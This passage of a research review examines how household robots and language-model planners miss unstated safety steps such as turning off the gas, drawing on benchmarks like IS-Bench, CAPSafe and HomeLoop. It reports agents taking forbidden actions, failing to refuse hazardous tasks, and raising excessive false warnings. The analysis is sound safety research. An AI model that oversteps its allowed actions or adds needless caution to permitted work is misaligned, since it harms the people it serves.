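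The robot first turns the instruction into a frame with a slot for each detail:

(pour, what: water, where: ?)

It then completes the frame with each object it can see and turns each version into a short sentence, such as "pour water to the cup". The language model calculates the probability of a sentence of *T* words as

p(u₁, …, u_T) = p(u₁) × p(u₂ | u₁) × … × p(u_T | u₁, …, u_{T−1})

where each factor is the probability of a word given the words before it. The robot picks the object whose sentence scores highest. The model learned from about 14,000 descriptions of steps in cooking videos and more than 150,000 recipes.

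To test it, Chen and colleagues asked paid workers to rate complete instructions for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. They then built 500 test cases, each with six candidate objects. In the main comparison, one object had an average rating above 4 and the other five were below 2.

| Method | Correct object |
|---|---|
| Language model | 70% |
| Counting how often the words appear together | 62% |
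| ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations | 52% |
| Comparing word meanings | 48% |
| Random choice | 15% |

The language model's accuracy ranged from 94% for "fill" to 50% for "dip" and "rub". Simple counting beat it on five of the eleven verbs, including "pour", where counting scored 74% and the model 60%. The task was also easier than choosing objects in a real kitchen, because the main comparison left out objects that the workers rated as neither clearly plausible nor clearly implausible.

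The experiment doesn't test the premise that people omit whatever is most probable, because the researchers removed the object themselves and used plausibility ratings to decide the right answer. The premise fits Grigoroglou and Papafragou's finding that adults seldom name the usual tool when they describe an action, but it has a weakness when a whole step is missing. A reader can tell from the verb "pour" that a destination has been left out, but nothing in "Boil some water, put a tea bag in a cup, pour the water on and let it brew" indicates that turning off the gas has been left out.

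A program could try extra sentences at every point in the instructions and keep any to which a language model assigns a high probability. However, the model learns its probabilities from recipes, and recipe writers are likely to omit the same steps as the person giving the instructions. The model can therefore assign a low probability to a step that cooks almost always perform.

### Why text underreports the obvious

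Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, challenge the assumption that people write about actions about as often as the actions happen. Reporting bias is their name for the mismatch. An invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose people turn off the gas after 95% of tea-makings but rarely write about it, whereas leaving it on makes a story worth telling:

| | Times in 1,000 tea-makings | Chance that someone writes about it | Mentions |
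|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turned off | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| Gas left on | 50 | 40% | 20 |

A program that counted mentions would conclude that people leave the gas on slightly more often than they turn it off.

Language models may do better because they don't simply count mentions. A model trained on text about turning off ovens, taps and heaters might extend the pattern to turning off a gas ring, even if few tea recipes mention it. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models' ability to generalise helped them estimate the plausibility of actions that are common but seldom mentioned. But the models also tended to overestimate very rare actions, which made the bias in their training text worse. Such a model might rate turning off the gas as more likely than a count of mentions would suggest, but still exaggerate the chance of a kitchen fire.

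ChatGPT's morning routine in the *Story Shaping* study included getting dressed, which is also encouraging, but it is a single story. A broader test would compare a model's assumptions with what people assume rather than with what they write. To make this comparison, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, built word-prediction prompts from people's answers in a psychological study. For household robots, researchers could similarly ask people what state a kitchen should be in after someone makes tea, then check whether a model gives the same answer.

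### GPT-3 as a household planner

Language models can also write a whole plan from the name of a task. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* with GPT-3 and several smaller models on 88 chores from VirtualHome. Each prompt contained one human-written plan for another chore as an example.

GPT-3's plans often used phrases that the simulator didn't recognise, such as "open TV" for switching on the TV. A second model therefore replaced each step with the most similar command the simulator allowed, and GPT-3 continued from the corrected step. The researchers measured whether the plans could run and asked ten people to judge whether the steps would complete the task.

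| | Judged correct | Could run | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78% | 8% | 9.7 |
| GPT-3 with replaced steps | 66% | 73% | 7.4 |
| People | 70% | 100% | 9.7 |

A complete plan can fail because of its wording, so the 8% doesn't measure omission. The comparison with people also favours GPT-3, which could write freely while the people had to use the simulator's fixed set of blocks.

Replacing GPT-3's steps with simulator commands made the plans shorter. Huang and colleagues found that some plans ended too early because the simulator had no command close enough to the next step GPT-3 generated. A language model can therefore generate a step that the final plan omits. For example, if a robot has no command for checking a flame, a planner restricted to the robot's commands can't include the check.

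Neither measure detects missing steps that the task can be completed without. A plan that takes milk from a closed fridge can't run, but one that leaves the fridge open afterwards can. The human judges, like VirtualHome's raters, only had to decide whether the task could be completed. They may even have overlooked required steps. GPT-2, a much smaller model, reduced "Go to sleep" to the single step "Go to bed", and Huang and colleagues suspect that people sometimes accepted such plans because they overlooked the common-sense actions the model had left out.

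GPT-3 is several generations old, so these scores don't indicate how many unstated steps a current model would supply. The measures give no credit for supplying such steps, whichever model is tested, so a newer model could include the gas step every time without scoring higher.

### Asking for a demonstration of the missing part

Most people don't know which parts of a task a robot can't do, so they have to demonstrate the whole task, including the parts the robot has already learned. In *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning*, Diehl, Chakraborti and Ramirez-Amaro developed a way for the robot to identify the missing steps itself.

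The robot has a list of facts about its surroundings, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. If it finds none, it changes facts about the starting state until a plan becomes possible. It looks for the altered state *I′* that differs from the real state *I* in the fewest facts:

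minimise |I Δ I′|, such that the robot can reach the goal from I′

The paper calls I Δ I′, the set of facts that differ between I and I′, an "excuse". The robot then asks the person to show how to make those facts true.

In the first of the paper's two kitchen tasks, the robot had to put a red plate in a pink drawer. It knew how to pick up the plate and put it in an open drawer, but not how to open a closed one. Changing one fact, that the drawer was closed, would make the task possible, so the robot asked for a demonstration of opening it. In the second task, the robot could open the drawer, but a chair was in the way, so it asked someone to clear the way to it.

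Five PhD students with little experience of virtual reality tried both tasks in a simulated kitchen. For each task, they demonstrated the missing part, then the whole task, then the missing part again. Demonstrations of only the missing part were 61% shorter on average (about 6 seconds instead of 17) and contained 72% fewer actions. The robot could then plan the whole task in every case, and the students were confident that they had understood the request (6.2 out of 7).

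This pilot study tested a short task with one gap at a time. Diehl and colleagues expect a larger saving when a long task lacks one action, and a smaller one when several parts are missing. They also point out that someone asked to clear the drawer might move the chair to a place where it blocks the plate. The program also treats all changes of the same size as equally good, so it could ask for the plate to be in the drawer, which takes longer to demonstrate than opening the drawer.

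A requested demonstration can also include steps the robot didn't ask for. If the robot can neither move the chair nor open the drawer, and asks only about the drawer, the person has to move the chair first, so the demonstration includes both steps.

### Why the planner doesn't ask about the gas

The search for an excuse begins only when the robot has no way to reach its goal. Diehl and colleagues acknowledge that people also use demonstrations to show a better way of doing something, but their method doesn't cover that. Applied to tea on a gas hob, it would work like this:

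| What the robot can't do | Goal | Can it reach the goal? | What it might ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | Tea in the cup | No | A full kettle |
| Turn off the gas | Tea in the cup | Yes | Nothing |
| Turn off the gas | Tea in the cup and the gas off | No | Boiled water |

In the second row, the robot makes the tea, meets its goal and leaves the ring lit. No fact needs changing, so the robot has nothing to ask about.

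In the last row, a designer has added the gas to the goal, but the robot still asks about something else. The program can change only the starting state, in which the gas is already off. The smallest change that makes the goal possible is to start with the water already boiled, because the robot then doesn't need to light the gas. The robot sees the step it lacked if the person responds by boiling water on the hob and turning off the ring, but not if they leave the ring lit or use an electric kettle.

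Checks are harder still, because the system learns actions from hand movements and changes to objects, and a glance at the flame involves neither. Even if a designer gave the robot a "check the flame" action, the planner would use it only if another action or the goal depended on the result.

### What Distill removes

Some designers worry instead that people give robots too many steps. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, give the example of a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the hallway, it may still go to the empty room before coming back to deliver the medication. The nurse mentioned the room only because patients are usually in their rooms.

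Their web interface first has the person turn a plain-language description into a list of actions. It then removes actions that the robot can work out from later ones. For example, delivering ibuprofen to a doctor implies picking up the ibuprofen and finding the doctor. The person can restore any removed action. Finally, the person chooses whether each remaining action matters in itself or only for its result, and which actions can happen in any order.

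Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people online. About half had to give the robot two preset goals in a simulated hospital, and the rest chose their own task.

| | Set goals | Own task |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions in the person's list | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| After the program removed some | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| After the person reviewed the result | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| People who restored at least one action | 18% | 40% |
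| Robot's steps in a rearranged hospital, original list | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| Robot's steps in a rearranged hospital, final version | 17.8 | 9.5 |

The shorter lists made the robot more efficient, especially when the researchers moved objects around. Removing required steps does little harm as long as the planner can put them back, and it keeps the robot from following details that no longer apply.

Shortening a list is dangerous when it removes steps that the planner can't put back. Suppose a nurse's list includes checking the label before delivering the medication. If the planner's model of the hospital doesn't represent whether the label has been checked, a program that looks for the shortest list with the same result could remove the check. An instruction to turn off the gas would be less likely to be removed, because it changes something and no later action implies it, but only if the model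 includes the state of the gas.

Li and Porfirio recognise that their program can be wrong about which actions matter if its planning model is wrong, so they let people override it. Of the participants who chose their own task, 40% restored at least one action. Some of the restored actions may have been redundant, but people can have reasons that aren't in the planning model. One participant wanted the robot to give medication directly to the doctor to avoid liability. Another said that the procedure mattered more than the end result.

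The study's main measure of efficiency doesn't account for such reasons, because it counts every extra step as inefficient. When one participant restored an action and the robot's plan grew from 8 steps to 10, the paper treated this as an example of the risk of letting people intervene.

The review also shows people only the actions they listed, so it gives them little help in noticing what they forgot. Of the 28 lists from people with set goals, 7 failed to achieve both goals after the program had shortened them, and reviewing the lists didn't raise the number that succeeded. A company that saved only the shortened lists as examples for training another robot would be deliberately leaving out the obvious steps, and the new robot might lack the planner that was supposed to restore them.

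Li and Porfirio first tried using language models to decide which actions to remove. The models often gave unreliable results without explicit information about how a person's wishes correspond to actions, so the researchers used a fixed algorithm instead. They still see a role for language models in correcting people's mistakes, which the algorithm can't do.

### Using text to choose the questions

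Combining a language model with questions to the person seems more promising than using either alone. The model can suggest a step that a demonstration might omit and a planner would never look for, and the person can confirm whether it matters in their kitchen. Chen and colleagues planned to have their robot start a conversation when the language model wasn't confident. But low confidence is a poor signal of omitted steps, because a model trained on recipes could be very confident in a plan for tea that never mentions the gas.

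A better rule is to take into account how bad a mistake would be. Suppose wrongly leaving the gas on is 100 times as bad as annoying the owner with a question. If the robot would otherwise skip turning off the gas, it should ask whenever the chance that the step is needed is above 1%. If reporting bias leads the model to estimate that chance at 5% when it is really 95%, a robot that includes only probable steps won't turn off the gas, but one that also weighs the harm will still ask.

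So the model can still be useful if it badly underestimates a step, as long as it suggests the step at all. A low threshold also produces many questions, and an owner who has to answer thirty of them before getting tea will soon stop using the robot. Saving the answers would help, since the gas needs to be turned off every time. The robot could also ask what the kitchen should be like once the tea is ready. Like the structured questions in the surgical interviews, this question could reveal several steps at once, including some the model had not suggested.

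## Household safety steps that people leave unsaid

Many household safety steps, such as turning off the gas after making tea or unplugging the iron after pressing a shirt, come after the task has achieved its purpose. Psychologists call forgetting such a step a postcompletion error. In *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, Byrne and Bovair (1997) give the example of someone who withdraws cash and leaves the bank card in the machine. They explain the error with a model of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

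### How often people forget the last step

*Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* reports a laboratory task in which the effect of extra memory load depended on a person's working memory capacity. The paper puts this interaction at 45% and describes a computer model that reproduces it. The model also reproduces a 30% effect of interruptions on postcompletion errors in a stock-trading task by Ratwani and Trafton.

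In Reason's (2002) *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, 95 people rated 15 steps that someone might leave out when photocopying. Taking the last original out of the machine received the highest rating, as Reason had predicted from the features of the step. The ratings don't measure how often people actually leave an original behind.

The laboratory figures don't apply to home kitchens either, because researchers design the laboratory tasks to produce errors. People make few mistakes in tasks they know well. In Botvinick and Bylsma's 2005 study of coffee making, the error rate reached only 4% even when interruptions came at the most disruptive moment. That figure covers mistakes of all kinds, so the rate for the final step alone could be higher or lower.

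Even a 4% rate would matter if a robot copied it. A robot that made tea once a day would leave the gas on about 15 times a year.

### Forgetting a step and failing to mention it

Forgetting to turn off the gas and failing to mention it leave different evidence:

| | Instructions | Complete recording | Kitchen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person forgets the step | May include it | Doesn't show it | Gas on |
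| The person does the step but doesn't mention it | Leave it out | Shows it | Gas off |

If nine in ten descriptions of a routine as familiar as making tea leave out a step, forgetting is unlikely to be the main reason. More likely, people do the step and see no need to mention it.

People may be especially likely to leave out safety steps because these are often obvious and unnecessary for the result. But people also warn each other about danger, so they might be less likely to omit these steps. Someone teaching a child to iron would probably mention switching off the iron before explaining how to fold the shirt. How often people mention switching off a hob or an iron is an open question. VirtualHome's chart of common actions ranks switching on above switching off, but this is only a hint because the chart combines all appliances.

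Researchers could answer the question fairly easily with a collection such as DeScript, which has about 100 accounts of each situation. They would count only accounts in which somebody has to switch the appliance off, since many electric kettles switch themselves off. They would also note where each account ends, and compare the mention rate with that of a step such as switching the appliance on. If 10 of 100 accounts mentioned switching off, the true rate would probably lie between about 6% and 17%. If none did, it would probably be below 3%. At such rates, merging the accounts would often discard the step, and a reward based on mentions would be too small to teach it.

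### A safety step at the right moment

Tests of household robots show whether a robot's planner supplies safety steps that its instructions leave out, though they don't measure which steps people mention. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. In each scenario, a model that can interpret images and text gets an instruction such as "cook noodles" and views from several cameras, and it chooses one action at a time.

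The benchmark ties each safety condition to a risky action. If the agent switches on the stove, it must later switch it off. If the agent puts an apple on a stained plate, it must already have wiped the plate. An agent that wipes the plate afterwards fails, even though the plate ends up just as clean. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before the risky action and three quarters after it.

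Lu and colleagues tried three kinds of reminder on the agent: a general instruction to consider hazards, an instruction to list the hazards before planning, and a statement of the exact safety conditions. The last two columns below give the share of triggered conditions that the agent met.

| Model | Reminder | Task completed | Completed safely | Conditions met before risky actions | Conditions met after risky actions |
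|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 81% | 34% | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | List hazards first | 54% | 34% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Exact conditions | 76% | 68% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 79% | 43% | 30% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List hazards first | 75% | 53% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exact conditions | 66% | 59% | 100% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 76% | 39% | 24% | 82% |
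| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | List hazards first | 56% | 34% | 52% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Exact conditions | 84% | 66% | 91% | 86% |

People tend to forget steps at the end, but these models were much worse at steps that had to come first. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out many of the later steps from its own list of past actions. For example, if the list shows that it switched on the stove, it can infer that it needs to switch it off, but it has to look at a plate to notice that the plate is dirty.

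Across all the models tested, asking for a list of hazards raised the share of conditions met by an average of 9.3 percentage points and lowered task completion by an average of 9.4 points. Stating the exact conditions worked much better, but this requires someone to know them in advance.

The test provides limited evidence about unmentioned steps for two reasons. Even the weakest prompt included an instruction to think about hazards, so the agents were never tested without a mention of safety. The agents also had 18 kinds of action, including opening, wiping and switching off, but none for looking at something, so a check such as glancing at the flame couldn't count as a step.

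### Newer models and longer tasks

The models in IS-Bench date from 2025 or earlier. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 507 household samples. In 248 of them, the risk comes from how objects are arranged, such as a fragile object sitting on something the robot is about to move. The agent has to meet the safety condition before taking the risky action. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks but only 40% safely. It completed 93% of control tasks without the risky arrangement, and 65% safely.

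Yang and colleagues tested extra safety prompts on tasks involving objects resting on other objects. They first gave the agents relevant safety tips, then asked them to turn each tip into an action or a caution. Some models became safer, but some also completed fewer tasks.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) uses longer tasks with many hazards at once. Its 243 tasks average about 22 steps and 12 hazards, of which 5 arise during the task and 7 remain to be dealt with afterwards. A model receives a written description of every object and writes a complete plan. A simulator then checks for danger before each action and checks the kitchen at the end. For example, a robot that microwaves a slice of potato must first take out a metal spoon, and afterwards leave the microwave, stove and tap off and the fridge closed.

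Gemini 3 Pro did best, completing 78% of the tasks safely with the most helpful prompt. Of its 37 unsafe plans with that prompt, 62% had their hazards at the end of the task. This differs from the pattern in IS-Bench, perhaps because the written descriptions state that a plate is dirty or a spoon is metal, so the model doesn't have to identify these details from an image. Most of the other models still failed mainly during the task.

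Farag and colleagues also asked the models whether single actions were safe. GPT-5-mini identified 97.4% of the unsafe ones. If a task had 12 hazards and the model caught each independently at that rate, it would avoid all of them in 0.974¹² = 73% of tasks. With the basic planning prompt, only 30% of its plans were safe, so accumulated small errors can't explain most of the gap between 97.4% and 30%. It seems that the model can identify many of these dangerous actions when asked but often fails to avoid them when planning, much as the surgeons could describe steps in interviews that they had left out when teaching.

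A robot with a camera must also decide when to look. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a simulated robot in a house with smoke alarms, leak sensors and other connected devices. Four of the 20 tasks begin with the same smoke alarm, but the cause may be a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident cooking, or a faulty sensor. The benchmark checks both the final state and what happens before it. In the overheating-pan task, the simulation continues after the robot stops, so a robot that leaves too early fails when the pan ignites.

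Six models each attempted all 20 HomeLoop tasks twice. The best, Astra, passed 12 in each round. Of the 122 failed attempts, 42 included a forbidden action, such as shutting off the water because of a spill, and 16 lacked a required intervention. Another 11 lacked a required image, and few other tests can penalise a robot for not looking.

Astra switched off the stove about half a second after the smoke alarm, before taking any image, and did not identify the resident who was cooking until about 15 seconds later. There was time to check first, because the overheating pan took 170 seconds to ignite after the alarm and the models that looked first usually acted within 17 to 25 seconds. Some owners might still prefer an immediate shutoff to the risk of a fire.

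The robots did much worse when no alarm sounded. One task required the robot to lock up after the resident left. All six models failed it both times, although they often reacted to alarms within seconds. Locking up resembles the safety steps that people leave unsaid, because skipping it has no immediate effect.

### Refusing a dangerous request

SafeAgentBench, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, mainly tests whether an agent refuses to do something dangerous. Of its 750 household tasks, 450 are hazardous. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one agent using GPT-4 refused 7% of the detailed hazardous tasks and reached the dangerous result in 51%.

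When a request leaves out a safety step, the robot has to accept the request and add the missing step. Refusing is little help. "Make some tea" is a safe request, and a robot that refused it because gas can be dangerous would be useless.

### Why a hundred test runs can look safe

A developer who doesn't check safety steps directly might hope that accidents would reveal their absence. Suppose a robot never checks the flame, and this causes harm in 1 of 1,000 tea-makings. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* runs is

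P(no harm) = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Test runs | Chance of seeing no harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

A hundred successful runs would therefore be weak evidence that the robot lacks this fault. Testers would need about 3,000 runs, or 200 hours at four minutes each, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident. If 10,000 households each used the robot once a day, they would have about ten accidents a day in total.

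Trial-and-error learning has the same difficulty. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for each check and 1,000 for each accident, and skipping the check causes an accident in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average. Skipping then loses an average of 1 point per run, ten times what it saves. But about 90% of batches of 100 runs contain no accident, and in those batches skipping appears to be the better policy.

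Even 3,000 runs may not reveal a missing safety step if they all take place in one kitchen. If the burner there never blows out, the robot can light it every time without anyone noticing that it skips the flame check. ElMallah and colleagues found a related problem when they tested the model Gemma in ten more homes. In both attempts in the main experiment, which was set in a single house, Gemma left the stove on for a resident who was cooking. In the new homes, it switched the stove off in seven of the eight where they ran that task.

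A better test can expose the missing check before an accident happens. If the developer deliberately puts out the flame, a robot that never checks it will fail on the first run, and one that checks half the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five runs. The developer can also score the check itself, as IS-Bench scores wiping the plate. Scoring the check works even when the flame is burning normally.

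Both methods require someone to think of the flame in advance. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose safety principles, then removed risks that were very rare or hard to simulate. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their list of 41 hazard causes may also omit rare ones. *EMBGuard* (2026) evaluates a safety guardrail on IS-Bench but uses only the conditions that apply before an action, so the guardrail could get a perfect score without showing that it would make a robot turn off the stove afterwards.

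### Written rules and demonstrations with hazards

Once someone has identified a safety step, they can state it as a rule or demonstrate it. Farag and colleagues compared the two approaches in CAPSafe. Their basic prompt gave the models two examples of successful plans in kitchens without hazards. A second version showed plans for the same tasks that dealt with hazards in the kitchen. A third kept the hazard-free examples and added written safety guidelines.

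The figures are the share of tasks each model completed safely:

| Model | Hazard-free examples | Examples with hazards | Hazard-free examples and guidelines | Examples with hazards and guidelines | Both, plus a review of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 58% | 67% | 76% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 49% | 45% | 53% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 44% | 43% | 53% | 48% |
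| Qwen2.5-72B | 16% | 40% | 19% | 37% | 36% |

For all four models, examples with hazards worked much better than hazard-free ones. This supports staging demonstrations in kitchens where the safety step is necessary. If the cup is already clean, a correct demonstration contains no washing, so a learner doesn't see what to do with a dirty one. But these were written examples in a prompt, not recordings used to train a robot, and someone still had to list the hazards to stage.

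Written guidelines helped Gemini more than the examples did, but did little for Qwen. GPT-5 wrote the guidelines as a summary of the hazards in the dataset, so they had an advantage over a homeowner's rules because they covered the dangers the models would face.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) comes closer to testing omission during training. Its benchmark contains 200 household manipulation tasks with fixed safety conditions. The training instructions either omit the safety constraint, state it in ordinary words or express it in formal logic. Because the task and its safety conditions stay the same, the benchmark can measure the effect of leaving the constraint unsaid.

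### Checklists and steps that can't be skipped

A hazard checklist gives the robot a second chance to catch a missing step. The last column of the CAPSafe table shows results for a similar method, in which the model has to look for hazards in its own plan and revise it before acting. This step helped Claude, but GPT-5-mini's overall task completion fell from 80% to 61%, and it completed fewer tasks safely as a result.

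Checklists aren't fully reliable for people either. Dismukes (2007) describes five airline accidents in which experienced pilots forgot a simple step they had performed thousands of times. The other pilot didn't notice, and running the checklist didn't reveal the lapse. A robot won't skip a line out of boredom, but it could mark the gas as off because it has a record of turning the knob, without checking the burner.

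A designer can sometimes avoid relying on memory by changing the equipment. Many cash machines now have customers swipe their cards, so they can't leave them in the machine. A gas hob that shuts itself off when someone lifts the kettle would remove the last step for people and robots. This is more dependable than a reminder, but it doesn't help with hobs that are already installed.

### Learning constraints from what people always do

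A learner could also use demonstrations to infer constraints, which are rules it must not break. If everyone who makes tea takes the extra step of turning off the gas, the learner might conclude that a task must never end with the burner lit, even if nobody has listed gas as a hazard.

A single recording of someone forgetting the gas contradicts the rule. If people forget 4% of the time, the chance that 20 complete recordings contain no lapse is 0.96²⁰ = 44%, and with 100 recordings it is only 2%. Collecting more demonstrations therefore makes a strict constraint less likely to fit all of them.

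A learner can allow for occasional violations, but it then has to identify which ones are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

### When added checks make the robot worse

Each of these remedies can also make a robot slow or overcautious. CAPSafe's test of single actions had equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also 22.7% of the safe ones. In a home where only 10 of 1,000 actions were unsafe, those rates would produce about 10 correct warnings and 225 false ones. A 22-step task would have about five false warnings, and an owner who saw that many would probably turn the warnings off.

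Researchers can detect overcaution by including tasks that need no extra precautions. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) has ten tasks that are safe if the robot deals with a hazard, eight with no hazard, and five that are inherently unsafe. A robot that treats every glass of water as a danger to a phone should do badly on the hazard-free tasks. HomeLoop's resident who is cooking also tests for overcaution.

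The time a check takes is easier to justify when the harm it prevents is serious. If looking at the flame takes 5 seconds and prevents an accident in 1 of 1,000 runs, the robot spends 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, checking for each accident it prevents. That time is well worth spending to avoid a fire, but not to avoid a few drops of tea on the worktop.

Applying every rule would still be impractical. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) starts with 93 safety rules and trains a model to select the ones that apply to a given task and scene. At 5 seconds each, checking all 93 would take almost eight minutes, about twice as long as Land and colleagues' tea-makers needed for the whole job. Twelve irrelevant checks would add a minute, but the paper prioritizes finding every applicable rule over excluding irrelevant ones because a missed rule can leave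 a hazard in place.
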